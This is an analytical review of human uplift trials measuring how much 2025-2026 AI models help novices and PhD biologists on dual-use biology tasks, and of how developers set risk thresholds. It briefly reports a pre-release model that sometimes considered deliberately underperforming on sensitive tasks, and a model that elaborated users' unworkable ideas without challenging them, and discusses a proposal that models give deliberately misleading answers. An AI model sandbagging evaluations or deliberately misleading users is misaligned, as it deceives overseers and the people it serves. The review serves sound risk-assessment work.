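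Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They tested mid-2025 models with people who had almost no laboratory training, and a biology graduate who can tell good advice from bad might gain much more. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found the same problem in the participants' transcripts, as they report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026).

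## 2026: why novices gained on screen and hardly at the bench

In February 2026, the month the laboratory results appeared, a computer-based trial found nearly the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI models did far better on difficult biology problems than novices without them. Both trials used mid-2025 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks, the people or how they used the models.

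### Fifty-seven novices at a screen

Scale AI, an American company that supplies data for training AI models, ran the computer-based trial with SecureBio. Ten of the 57 participants, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through written questions over two months. They alternated between using AI and using the internet alone, so each person served as their own comparison, though the order was fixed rather than random. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task.

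| Task set | What it covers | Tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | General laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Research skills, such as reading figures | 28 | 1.5 hours |
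| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research questions in several parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Coding tasks in biology | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | One design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants working with AI could ask several models the same question and compare the answers. A third of all messages went to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those working without it had to avoid the AI-written summaries in search engines. The team couldn't rule out that some of them secretly used a chatbot, but most people on the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

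In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' share of correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as many. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices did better with AI on seven of the eight task sets, but the size of the gain varied a great deal:

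| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Fragment Design (ABC-Bench) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% |

On another ABC-Bench task, Screening Evasion, nobody in either group scored anything.

The roughly fivefold gain on the virology test depends heavily on the scoring, which gives no credit for partly right answers. If each question had five statements and the judgements were independent, novices without AI judged about 55% of statements correctly, little better than guessing, and novices with AI judged about 77% correctly. Novices with AI therefore made 1.4 times as many correct judgements but gave 5.4 times as many fully correct answers. Strict scoring is defensible because one wrong choice can also ruin an experiment, but readers who see only the fivefold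 figure will overestimate how much novices' understanding improved.

Novices with AI beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for virologists, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0% for experts. The experts stayed ahead on the molecular biology test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The extra time could explain some of the novices' lead over the experts, but it can't explain why novices did better with AI than without it, since they had the same limit in both conditions.

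Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the assisted novices' score. On LAB-Bench, it scored 60.5% and they scored 42.2%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. The evidence is weak because the set had only 18 questions and a few participants found questions from the exam posted in full online, which led the team to stop collecting data on it early.

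Long-Form Virology, where AI made no clear difference, is hard to interpret for other reasons. The researchers gave all participants the scientific paper behind the problem, so those without AI already had the main thing a model might have found for them. The instructions for people also left out a section worth three of the ten marks on the final part, so the team marked people out of seven and models out of ten.

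The trial's biggest weakness is that only ten people answered the written questions. They produced nearly 400 answers, and some had experience testing language models. Having participants alternate between conditions removes much of the effect of individual ability, so the trial is good evidence that AI helped these ten. It is weaker evidence of how much AI would help novices in general.

The claim about safeguards is weaker still. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting dual-use information, which could serve either research or harm. That figure counts people whose written comments, as categorized by a language model, showed no sign of difficulty, so it would include someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it. The percentages also match fractions of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so they probably count each person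 once per test. When the researchers ran four models alone on Long-Form Virology, two refused most or all of the prompts. The safeguards clearly didn't stop people from doing much better with AI, but the trial doesn't show how often the safeguards hindered them.

### Why clumsy hands can't be the whole explanation

In the laboratory trial, 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the internet-only arm completed the core tasks. If the models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.16, as they did in the on-screen trial, about 23% of the AI arm would have finished. The confidence interval excludes a figure that high, so low statistical power can't explain the whole gap between the two trials. For virus production alone, the data are barely consistent with an effect as large as the one on screen.

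The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the manual skill and trained eye that a model can't supply. Hong and colleagues found some support for this in the exit survey, where both arms rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. A video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in text. Both arms could watch the videos, so the internet-only arm already had a good substitute for part of what a chatbot might teach.

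A lack of tacit knowledge is a better explanation for why few people succeeded than for why the two arms did equally well. Suppose a model raises the share of novices with a workable plan from 30% to 60%, and 40% of people with a workable plan can carry it out. The success rate would then double from 12% to 24%. A shortage of hands-on skill makes successes rarer and uplift harder to detect, but it doesn't cancel the benefit of a better plan. For the two arms to succeed equally often, the models must also have failed to improve the plans, or people must have failed to follow them.

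The results for individual tasks don't fit the usual explanation well either. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, the task expected to depend most on touch and judgement. The AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm at molecular cloning, which involves much more work with DNA sequences on a computer. Hong and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct advice for cloning.

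### Asking the right question

Novices in the computer-based trial could paste their questions, which experts had written in technical terms, into a chatbot. About 80% of those with AI asked for a direct answer at some point. Participants in the laboratory had to write their own questions, which meant noticing that something was wrong, deciding what mattered and describing it without knowing the terms a biologist would use.

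Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason good benchmark scores didn't carry over to the laboratory. If that's right, the computer-based trial left out one of the hardest parts of using a model, and its result provides little evidence about people who start without a well-written question.

Even when they asked a good question, novices missed much of what the models could offer. More than 80% of those with AI tried to check its answers, and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing them. Checking is usually good practice, but a person who barely beats chance without AI will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. That may not hold outside a test, because someone who defers to a model that is usually right about virology will do well on virology questions but badly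 wherever the model is wrong.

Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% confident, novices with AI were right about 45% of the time, and novices without it about 35%.

Poor elicitation may have held people back in the laboratory as well. The AI arm did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day, but its members became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping. Over the same period, people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI arm's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work.

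It's not clear that more practice would have fixed this. A standard increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success at cell culture, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use could be associated with better or worse results. The amount of use also doesn't measure skill, since someone can spend an hour arguing with a wrong answer.

### Wrong materials, wrong method

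Better questions would not have helped if the models didn't know the answers. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis of the laboratory trial based on participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at an early part of the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. Everything they needed for this choice was on a computer, so a language model ought to help with it.

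The original trial data suggested that almost everyone had got past this point. In the AI arm, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 completed the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench.

But many people had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore relied on each person's notebook entry for their last attempt.

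| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By this count, 31 people had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 failed despite having a workable one. The success rate at the hands-on step rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may explain part of the missing uplift, and that lack of manual skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

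They say the rate "could be as high as" 41%, and the caution is necessary because the 29 people who chose the right materials may have been more capable or more careful than the other 31. Given the right materials, those 31 might have failed more often. If all of them would have failed, the hands-on success rate among the 60 would be only 20%. The 41% is also imprecise because it is based on just 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 61%.

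Classifying participants by their last attempt may raise the figure further. Participants could try as often as they liked, so someone who began with the right materials, spoiled the experiment through poor technique and then switched to the wrong materials would count as having chosen badly, even though technique caused the first failure. Nobody who succeeded could be misclassified in this way.

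The trial's intermediate results offer a check that mostly avoids these problems. The task required two DNA products, and 22 people in the AI arm got at least one of them substantially right. The two products take nearly the same manual skill to make, so at least 37% of the 60 people who requested materials could do the bench work, and others might have managed it with better advice. This supports the reanalysis's main point, though making one product once is easier than making both without a mistake.

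The 41% describes how well people carried out a good plan, not how much AI changed their chance of having one. Measuring that would require the same count for the internet-only arm, where 14 of 76 people completed the cloning task. The models apparently made people faster but not more accurate. Hong and colleagues found that the AI arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates.

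Participants may also have made some wrong choices by misreading or ignoring good advice. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because both teams found in the transcripts that the models often gave wrong answers. A wrong answer can be worse than none, because a novice may spend days on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers would deter misuse better than refusals, since a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't compare the two, and a company that adopted the idea would also mislead students and working scientists.

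### Putting old questions to new models

If bad advice held novices back in 2025, better models might help them more. Rodriguez and colleagues compared how older and newer models handled the problems participants had faced, and report that the 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered most in the trial. In the cloning task, a 2026 model recommended the right pieces and method, which a mid-2025 model had gotten wrong. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift.

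Replaying old prompts addresses the complaint about expert language. The prompts come from real novices and keep their vagueness and missing details, so they test a model more realistically than a specialist's questions can. Once a trial has produced a set of transcripts, researchers can also run every new model on them in an afternoon.

However, replaying a novice's old messages to a newer model measures the quality of the advice, not what people do with it. Researchers can test the opening message fairly, but the later messages were replies to the old model, so the replay becomes less realistic the longer it runs. If the 2025 model gave bad advice and the novice replied with a confused question, that question makes little sense after good advice from the 2026 model.

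The method also works best when the right answer is known. Rodriguez and colleagues chose the cloning step partly because they expected models to help with it and because the notebooks made the outcome easy to verify. Few questions about struggling cells have an answer that researchers can check afterwards. Improvement on the cloning choice may therefore overstate improvement across the whole workflow. The correct choice is also now public, so later models may have it in their training data.

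The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of how much perfect advice at this step would have helped. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones and the right method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes instead of 12. That would be 32% of its 77 participants, compared with 18% in the internet-only arm. If the people who had chosen badly were also worse at the bench, the total would be between 12 and 25. The estimate leaves out the 17 people who never requested materials, though a better model might have helped some of them start.

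Even the top of that range is far below the planners' forecast that 85.5% of the AI arm would succeed at cloning. The replay is a good reason to run another trial, but it can't replace one. A new trial would need about 165 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32%. A cheaper option would be to give new novices only the planning part of the task, with or without a 2026 model, and see how many choose correctly.

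### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Researchers also disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory experience provides. In October 2026, SecureBio scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience argued against relying on it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They say people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills as different as handling a pipette and diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. The term covers muscle memory, knowledge that exists only in a team that works together, and judgement that an expert could write down but usually hasn't.

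Jia and colleagues rank the skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new kinds of failure | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, which novices can learn within weeks from freely available material. They also argue that many procedures tolerate some mistakes. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year, some still at school, who enter iGEM, a synthetic biology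 competition.

Most of those students had teachers, so their results show that people can learn the skills with help, but not that they can learn them alone. The laboratory trial is better evidence of what people can learn without a teacher, because its staff taught participants nothing about the tasks. About four in five people in each arm met the standard for measuring liquids with a pipette, and 62% of all participants succeeded at cell culture, so Jia and colleagues seem to be right about manual techniques. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence in eight weeks, which fits Jia and colleagues' estimate that following a whole procedure takes weeks to months.

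The argument depends mostly on the claim that the simplest route needs only basic skills. This is also the hardest part for an outsider to check, because nobody can responsibly publish the details that would settle it and no public trial has tested a complete route.

Those who see a barrier at the bench argue that biologists learn through practice. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, compares the field to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under their guidance. Instructions don't replace this, because they leave out much of what makes the work succeed. According to the Hindustan Times, the virologist Michael Imperiale sees the difficulty in moving from theory to practice, where a scientist has to know why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

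History provides some support. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on an oral history of the American and Soviet weapons programmes to argue that analysts borrowed a framework from nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is access to materials and technology. Biological technology is on general sale because it has so many peaceful uses, so analysts concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. In her view, they overlooked the knowledge required, which is much harder to pass on than the technology.

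The strongest version of the case is about whole projects rather than single skills. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that every step has to succeed, so seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance overall. She argues that AI can help with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps are physical, so the chance of completing the project stays extremely low.

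Her arithmetic is right, but it assumes one attempt at each step. With two attempts at each, the chance of getting through all seven is about 13%. Help with only some steps can still matter. If a model raised the chance of success at two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the overall chance with one attempt at each would more than triple, from 0.8% to 2.5%. That is still low for one person, but it matters if many people try.

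Olvera also counts DNA assembly among the physical steps that AI does little for, but the reanalysis suggests that such steps depend partly on planning. In the AI arm, more people had the wrong plan for assembling DNA than failed with the right one, and a better model can correct a plan. Her stronger point is that the trial used a simpler virus than a real attacker might and left out everything that comes after making it.

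Both sides agree that basic techniques can be learned and that expert troubleshooting takes years to learn. They disagree about how much troubleshooting a dangerous project needs. AI makes that question more pressing because troubleshooting is what models do best in written tests. By May 2026, according to the Hindustan Times, the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% on the virology test without human help. If novices could get that level of help at the bench, inexperience would be a much weaker barrier than it is now. The 2025 trial shows that they could not get it from that summer's models, and there is no comparable public result for newer ones.

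Automation might also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and operate the equipment. Its users need less practical skill than they would at a bench, but people built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and Turner stresses that they don't establish whether a novice could use such a system for dangerous work.

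## 2025 to 2026: developers' own trials, from novices to PhD biologists

Independent laboratory trials take so long to run and publish that newer models have usually replaced the ones they tested. An AI developer can test a model before release and with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic appears to have published more developer-run trials than any other company, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Its first participants were novices, and it later recruited people with PhDs as the decisions it faced changed.

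The table lists the main trials. A critical failure is a mistake serious enough to ruin a plan by itself.

| Model and task | People with the model | Internet only | Time | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attack plan | Small groups | Small groups | – | Seemed better than the internet alone |
| Claude Opus 4, attack plan | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | Up to 2 days | Much higher scores, fewer critical failures |
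| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, virology procedure | – | – | – | 1.32 times the control score, 9.6 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4, virology procedure | – | – | 2 days | 1.82 times the control score, 8.4 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.5, virology procedure | 10 | 11 | 16 hours over 4 days | 1.97 times the control score, 5.8 critical failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6, virology procedure | 10 | 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 6.6 critical failures |
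| Claude Mythos Preview, virology procedure | 12 | The same 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario | 10 | None reported | Up to 16 hours | No plan both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed |
| Claude Mythos 5, catastrophic scenario | 5 teams of 3 | None reported | – | No plan free of critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, chemical agent | 7 | 3 | – | "Significant uplift", no scores |

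Anthropic gives these averages in its text without error ranges, and it has not reported a workable plan from any of the trials.

### Novices with two days to write a plan

In early 2025, Anthropic tested whether Claude could help novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) describes the test, which involved small groups of Anthropic employees and outside participants from Sepal AI, a data company. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but they didn't all use the same model. The outside participants had two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of them built to refuse less, while the employees had either another preview or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

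Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps, but it believed the models were approaching the threshold for stricter safeguards.

Claude Opus 4 followed in May. In its trial, contractors from Sepal AI and Mercor wrote plans using basic internet resources, either with or without Claude, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). This time the model had no safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric, and the people with Claude scored much higher.

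Anthropic contrasts this result with RAND's earlier finding of no significant difference, and sees it as a sign of how much models had improved. Better models probably explain part of the change, but RAND's teams used public models that often refused to answer, so removing the safeguards may also explain some of it.

A trial with ten people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.25 standard deviations. A clear result from a trial this small suggests a large effect, but small trials with striking results also tend to exaggerate the effect's size.

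### PhD biologists and a difficult virus

For a harder test, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and the marking scheme, which lists 18 possible critical failures.

Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic set two thresholds that it would treat as an important signal of growing capability: an average score more than twice the control group's, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The model met neither, with 1.97 times the control score and 5.8 failures (a later system card gives 5.6).

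People with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668 out of 1, so the control group must have averaged about 0.34. An average of about 0.68 would have met the threshold, but a difference of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful in a trial of 21 people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' averages would run from about 1.5 to 2.6.

The ratio also understates the progress between models. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 it rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, but the gain over the control group rose from about 0.22 to 0.33. The control group's score also rose, which Anthropic attributes to participants having four days instead of two. If a control group averaged more than half the available marks, no model could help participants double that score.

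In April 2026, Anthropic published the trial results for Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model that it had decided not to release generally. The trial had 28 participants, only 18 of whom were in the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet alone. Some accounts give 33 participants because they include five procedures that AI agents wrote without human help.

Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better procedures than the control group, but it shows the average scores only in a chart, which people have read differently. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card, puts the control group at 0.27, while figures of 0.37 for the control group and 0.64 for the Mythos Preview group have also circulated. If 0.64 is right, the ratio is about 2.4 with the lower control score, which is above the old threshold of 2, and about 1.7 with the higher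 one, which is below it.

The group averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the old threshold of 4.5 but clearly missed the threshold of 1.8 that Anthropic was using by then.

The new threshold is a better sign of danger. If the 18 mistakes were independent and equally likely, only about 1 procedure in 180 would have no critical failure at an average of 4.5, compared with about 1 in 7 at an average of 1.8. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the new threshold before seeing the results, and outsiders have good reason to be wary when a company moves a threshold just as its model reaches the old one.

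The best procedure written with Mythos Preview still had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

People with the newer Opus 4.6 had more critical failures on average than people with Opus 4.5, but they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four. Groups of ten are also too small to rank models released a few months apart.

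The biologists may also have contributed little themselves. The five procedures that AI agents wrote alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the procedures biologists wrote with the same model, and all five scored at or above the biologists' median. Five runs are too few to settle whether a PhD helped.

### Catastrophic scenarios, chemistry and a crop disease

Other scientists had already published a procedure for the virus in that trial, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone create a new threat. To test this, Anthropic gave ten PhD-level biologists access to Mythos Preview and up to 16 hours to write a plan for a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts found technical gaps in even the best plans. They also noticed that the model often elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it.

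Anthropic describes no control group for this exercise. Without one, the results could show whether anyone reached a fixed standard, but not how much the model had helped them, so the graders had to estimate that from the finished plan.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5, using five teams. Each had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models, similar to the mix RAND suggested in 2023. The teams felt that the model gave them moderate to high uplift at most stages, but they had only worked with the model, so they couldn't know how they would have done without it.

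The Mythos 5 chemistry trial compared seven people with a control group of three, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.9 standard deviations or more. Anthropic calls the participants non-experts. All ten were chemists with PhDs, but they lacked expertise in weapons.

The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose, protecting rice against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each spent 16 hours developing a strategy with a language-model expert and Mythos 5. Three were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

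Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, but the evidence is weak. If all six teams had been equally good, the generalists would have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Every team also had the model, so nobody knows how large the specialists' advantage would have been on this task without it.

Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Each two-person team put in about four working days of labour, so the estimate implies a speed-up of at least tenfold. However, this relies on experts' guesses about how long a colleague would need, which Anthropic could have measured by giving the task to a few teams without a model.

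### How the results affected safeguards

Anthropic's decisions have depended more on whether the company could still show that a model wasn't dangerous than on proof that it was. In its Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out a danger from tests that can establish one.

The Claude Opus 4 trial showed a large gain on written plans, but it did not show that anyone could carry one out. Anthropic switched on the AI Safety Level 3 protections for the model as a precaution.

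The rule-out approach is a reasonable way to use a small trial. A trial with ten people per group can't establish that a model is harmless, so under this approach the company adds safeguards while that uncertainty remains. If it had waited for proof of danger, small and inconclusive trials would have made release without safeguards more likely.

Anthropic has applied similar protections to its strongest models ever since, so another novice trial would have changed little. This probably explains the move to PhD biologists. It was still unclear whether a model had reached the next threshold, which concerns experts and new kinds of weapon.

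That threshold has changed. For Opus 4.5, it was whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted new thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model would reach CB-2 if it could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

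Anthropic soon acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this definition, because they make such teams more productive. It instead asked whether the model was like having constant access to a world-leading expert. The definition in the Mythos 5 card requires a model to be able to substitute for scarce human expertise.

The new wording makes sense, because a threshold that many existing models pass can't guide a decision. But it is also harder to meet, and the company made the change when its own model was approaching the threshold.

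For Mythos Preview, a panel's opinions counted for at least as much as the trials. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists question the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have treated 4s from at least a third of the panel as a possible sign of CB-2.

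Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended ideas and had poor strategic judgement, but described the decision as "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic nevertheless added filters to restrict advanced biology in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, and only vetted users can apply for fuller access. As with Opus 4, Anthropic added the protections because it was uncertain, not because someone in a trial had produced a workable weapon plan.

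For Claude Opus 5, released the next month, Anthropic ran no human trials or expert questioning. It reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, which it had already tested with people. This approach saves a lot of time and exposes fewer people to hazardous information, but it depends on ranking the two models correctly.

Automated tests couldn't provide that ranking, because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall and scored slightly higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, 59% to 56%. Anthropic relied partly on an experiment in which the models had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first attempt and none in its second, after getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence for deciding that a new model needs no human testing.

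### What other developers publish

The Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven developers in July 2025. It listed one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It should have credited at least OpenAI, which had published its 100-person study the year before.

Meta reportedly ran a novice trial for Llama 4, its 2025 model, but released neither the results nor the number of participants. Without those details, knowing that a trial took place can't reassure readers, who can't tell whether it had six participants or 200. The trial matters more than one on a model that stays on a company's servers, because anyone can download Llama 4 and Meta can't withdraw copies that people already have.

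Google DeepMind has said more about its tests than about their results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi contrasted Anthropic's 150-page document with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentioned a test without giving the result. He found several such omissions in Anthropic's document too.

Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of where participants went wrong could help an attacker avoid the same mistakes. But developers can publish the number of participants, the time they had, the average scores and the error ranges without revealing how to make a weapon. Amazon published this kind of information about its own trial, which had far more participants than all of Anthropic's trials combined.

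OpenAI's more recent public evidence is mainly from benchmarks, and outside testers have mostly used them too. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio ran four fixed question sets on a model, which set a new record on the virology test. An outside group can run such tests in the short time before a release, but they don't measure how much the model would help a person.

### Who checks the company's work

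A developer that tests its own product chooses the task, the participants, the threshold and what to publish. It has a commercial reason to find that the model is safe enough to release, but it may also want to look careful. Most of Anthropic's trials found some uplift and the company says so, which doesn't suggest that it hides uplift. Decisions about what counts as a worrying result and what follows from it need more scrutiny.

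A company's trials may also fail to show everything its own model can do. For the Mythos 5 trials, Anthropic used an early version without safeguards, but that version still sometimes considered refusing sensitive tasks or deliberately doing worse on them. Anthropic believes this made little difference, but it didn't compare that version directly with the final model.

Deloitte designed and graded trials, and external experts marked the scenario plans. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, questioned Opus 4.5 about biological threats for at least two or three days within a one-week window, but Anthropic published no findings from this. Hiring outside graders makes the marks more trustworthy, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company a say in the conclusion.

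The closest thing to an independent check is *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which covers a later model. Based on the public evidence, it agreed that the model probably didn't reach CB-2. Its main criticism was that the decision relied heavily on the subjective opinions of a few people. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

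The reviewers were also highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders test the model for other risks, such as those from AI acting autonomously. They wanted an independent assessor to see the unpublished data and be free to publish a conclusion.

The reviewers raised a narrower point about one of Anthropic's expert baselines, an RNA sequence design task that 57 skilled people had attempted. People had two to three hours, while the model had a limit of two hours and about $50 worth of text. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If so, the comparison understates what the model could do, whereas a safety test should err toward overstating it.

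More outside experts would help, but they wouldn't fix the trials' lack of statistical power. An independent assessor who saw every score from a chemistry trial with three people in the control group would still know very little about the size of the effect.

### Would experts become dangerous before novices?

Most public trials have studied novices, but some biosecurity researchers think this is the wrong group to watch. They argue that a model will help trained people reach a dangerous level of ability long before it helps novices do so. If they're right, a company that waits for novices to succeed will react too late.

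The evidence is mixed on the argument's starting claim, that experts get more out of a model because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. In its chemical tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more useful to users with more expertise. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though they also had a less restricted model. But the agents that matched the biologists on the virology task had no expert to guide them. Several of the specialists who questioned Mythos Preview thought that it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may just be worse at noticing errors outside their own field.

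The next step in the argument holds whether experts or novices gain more. An expert starts closer to being able to build a weapon, so even modest help could be enough, while a novice might gain far more and still fail, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggests. This is the strongest part of the argument, because a successful attack depends on the level of ability a person reaches, and uplift measures only how much they improve.

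Supporters also point to past attacks. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had graduate degrees in science. A senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. A few cases can't show who will attack in future, especially if AI changes who is able to, but they are evidence that trained people can be a threat.

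One reply is that there are far fewer experts than novices. If one person in a million would kill on a massive scale given the ability, there would be about 300 such people among roughly 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with a biology PhD. On those figures, raising the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points for the 300 would add as much expected harm as raising it by 15 points for the PhDs.

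The numbers are less uneven if "expert" includes people with some training. American universities award over a million biology degrees every ten years, at the rate Jia and colleagues cite. Many of these graduates know enough to use good advice but would get stuck at particular steps, and a model may help them most. Trials have mostly left them out because researchers tend to recruit either novices or PhDs.

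Another reply is that experts need less help. Specialists working with Mythos Preview could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic says experts already have access to credible routes to catastrophic harm. A model would mainly save them time. But few scientists are experts in every part of a complex project. A virologist may know little about the other stages, and a model that fills those gaps could replace colleagues who might report the plan or refuse to help.

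A model might also give experts an idea they would not have had. Kevin Esvelt (2025) tested this in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*. He asked graduate-trained biologists who were unfamiliar with mirror bacteria to predict the consequences of releasing them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Biologists with a language model did slightly worse than those without one, though the difference was not significant, and the model's invented claims misled some of those who used it.

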